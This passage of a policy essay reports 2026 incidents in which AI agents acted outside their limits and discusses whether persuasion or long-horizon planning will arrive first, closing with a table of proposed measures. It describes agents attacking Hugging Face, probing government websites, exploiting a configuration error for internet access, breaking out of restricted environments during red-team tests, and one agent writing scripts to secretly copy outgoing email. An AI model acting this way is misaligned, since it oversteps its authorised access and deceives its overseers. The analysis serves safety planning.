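In 2026 companies began to halt training when their agents acted outside their limits. OpenAI did so twice within three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Condon reports that the second came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour on government websites. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the second pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet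 access in September.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further vulnerabilities in a separate review. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

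Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). After its stock-market debut in November, it announced a longer delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down but described stopping altogether as "infeasible and undesirable".

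These pauses gave the companies time to repair their systems, and OpenAI did make real repairs. The pauses did much less to delay planning. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for 11 days delays them by about a tenth of a doubling, and stopping for six weeks delays them by about a third. Other companies can also keep working during a pause. Pausing reinforcement learning probably slows long-horizon agents more than written persuasion, so a much longer pause could increase persuasion's lead.

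Better containment doesn't make an agent less inclined to misbehave. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that this was caused by training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which describes the incident, also quotes Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2024 proposal to restrict planning agents, who warned that the events seen so far in cyberspace could easily happen in financial markets.

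### Changing the order

Changing the order, as Forethought suggests, would mean getting tools for coordination and for understanding events into wide use before superintelligent agents arrive. In 2021, Barnes similarly urged AI companies to support products that help people understand the world and to disallow marketing and persuasion.

The main objection is that general progress improves all these capabilities together. If one underlying level of ability determines when each milestone arrives, funding a favoured application won't change the order much. Forethought itself raises a version of this problem when it asks whether having one technology means another probably exists already. The evidence on persuasion supports the objection, since models learned to out-argue experts without any known project to teach them.

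The objection is weaker for products than for capabilities. A general model may be able to check facts, but somebody still has to build a convenient filter, test it and earn users' trust. Companies have little reason to pay for that, so a modest amount of charitable money could bring it forward by years. The same money would hardly affect the pace of coding agents, on which frontier companies spend billions of dollars. Funders therefore have a better chance of getting good filters into use before dangerous persuasion arrives than of delaying persuasion or planning.

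They would also have to watch for defensive research that could help people build manipulative models. A model that recognises manipulation accurately enough to block it could also be used to train another model to manipulate, by rewarding the outputs it flags. The UK AI Security Institute withholds its persuasion transcripts partly for a similar reason. Tools that check facts carry less of this risk than tools that predict what will change someone's mind.

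The table groups the main proposals by the order of emergence that would make early work on them worthwhile. A measure that isn't urgent under one order may still be needed later.

| Measure | When early work pays off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for manipulation and loss of control | Either order | They show which danger is arriving first |
| Not training models on simple user approval | Either order | It reduces flattery in chatbots and in agents that report to people |
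| Building fact-checking tools and research on a Scientist AI | Either order | Both could help people judge claims and agents' plans |
| Legal limits on long-term planning agents | Either order | Governments need them before such agents exist, and persuasive AI could make them harder to pass |
| Pausing training when agents break out of their limits | Either order | Agents have already done so |
| Getting the public to adopt filters quickly | Only if persuasion leads | People have to trust the filters before persuasive systems are common |
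| Length limits on campaign and sales chatbots | Only if persuasion leads | A capable planner could spread its influence over many short contacts |
| Limits on companion bots' influence over opinions | Only if persuasion leads | That influence takes months to build, and capable agents would be the more urgent problem if they came first |
| MONA with human overseers | Only if planning leads | Overseers have to be able to resist the agent's arguments |
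| Speeding up coordination tools to get ahead of agents | Only if planning would otherwise lead | The aim is to avoid facing advanced agents with today's institutions |
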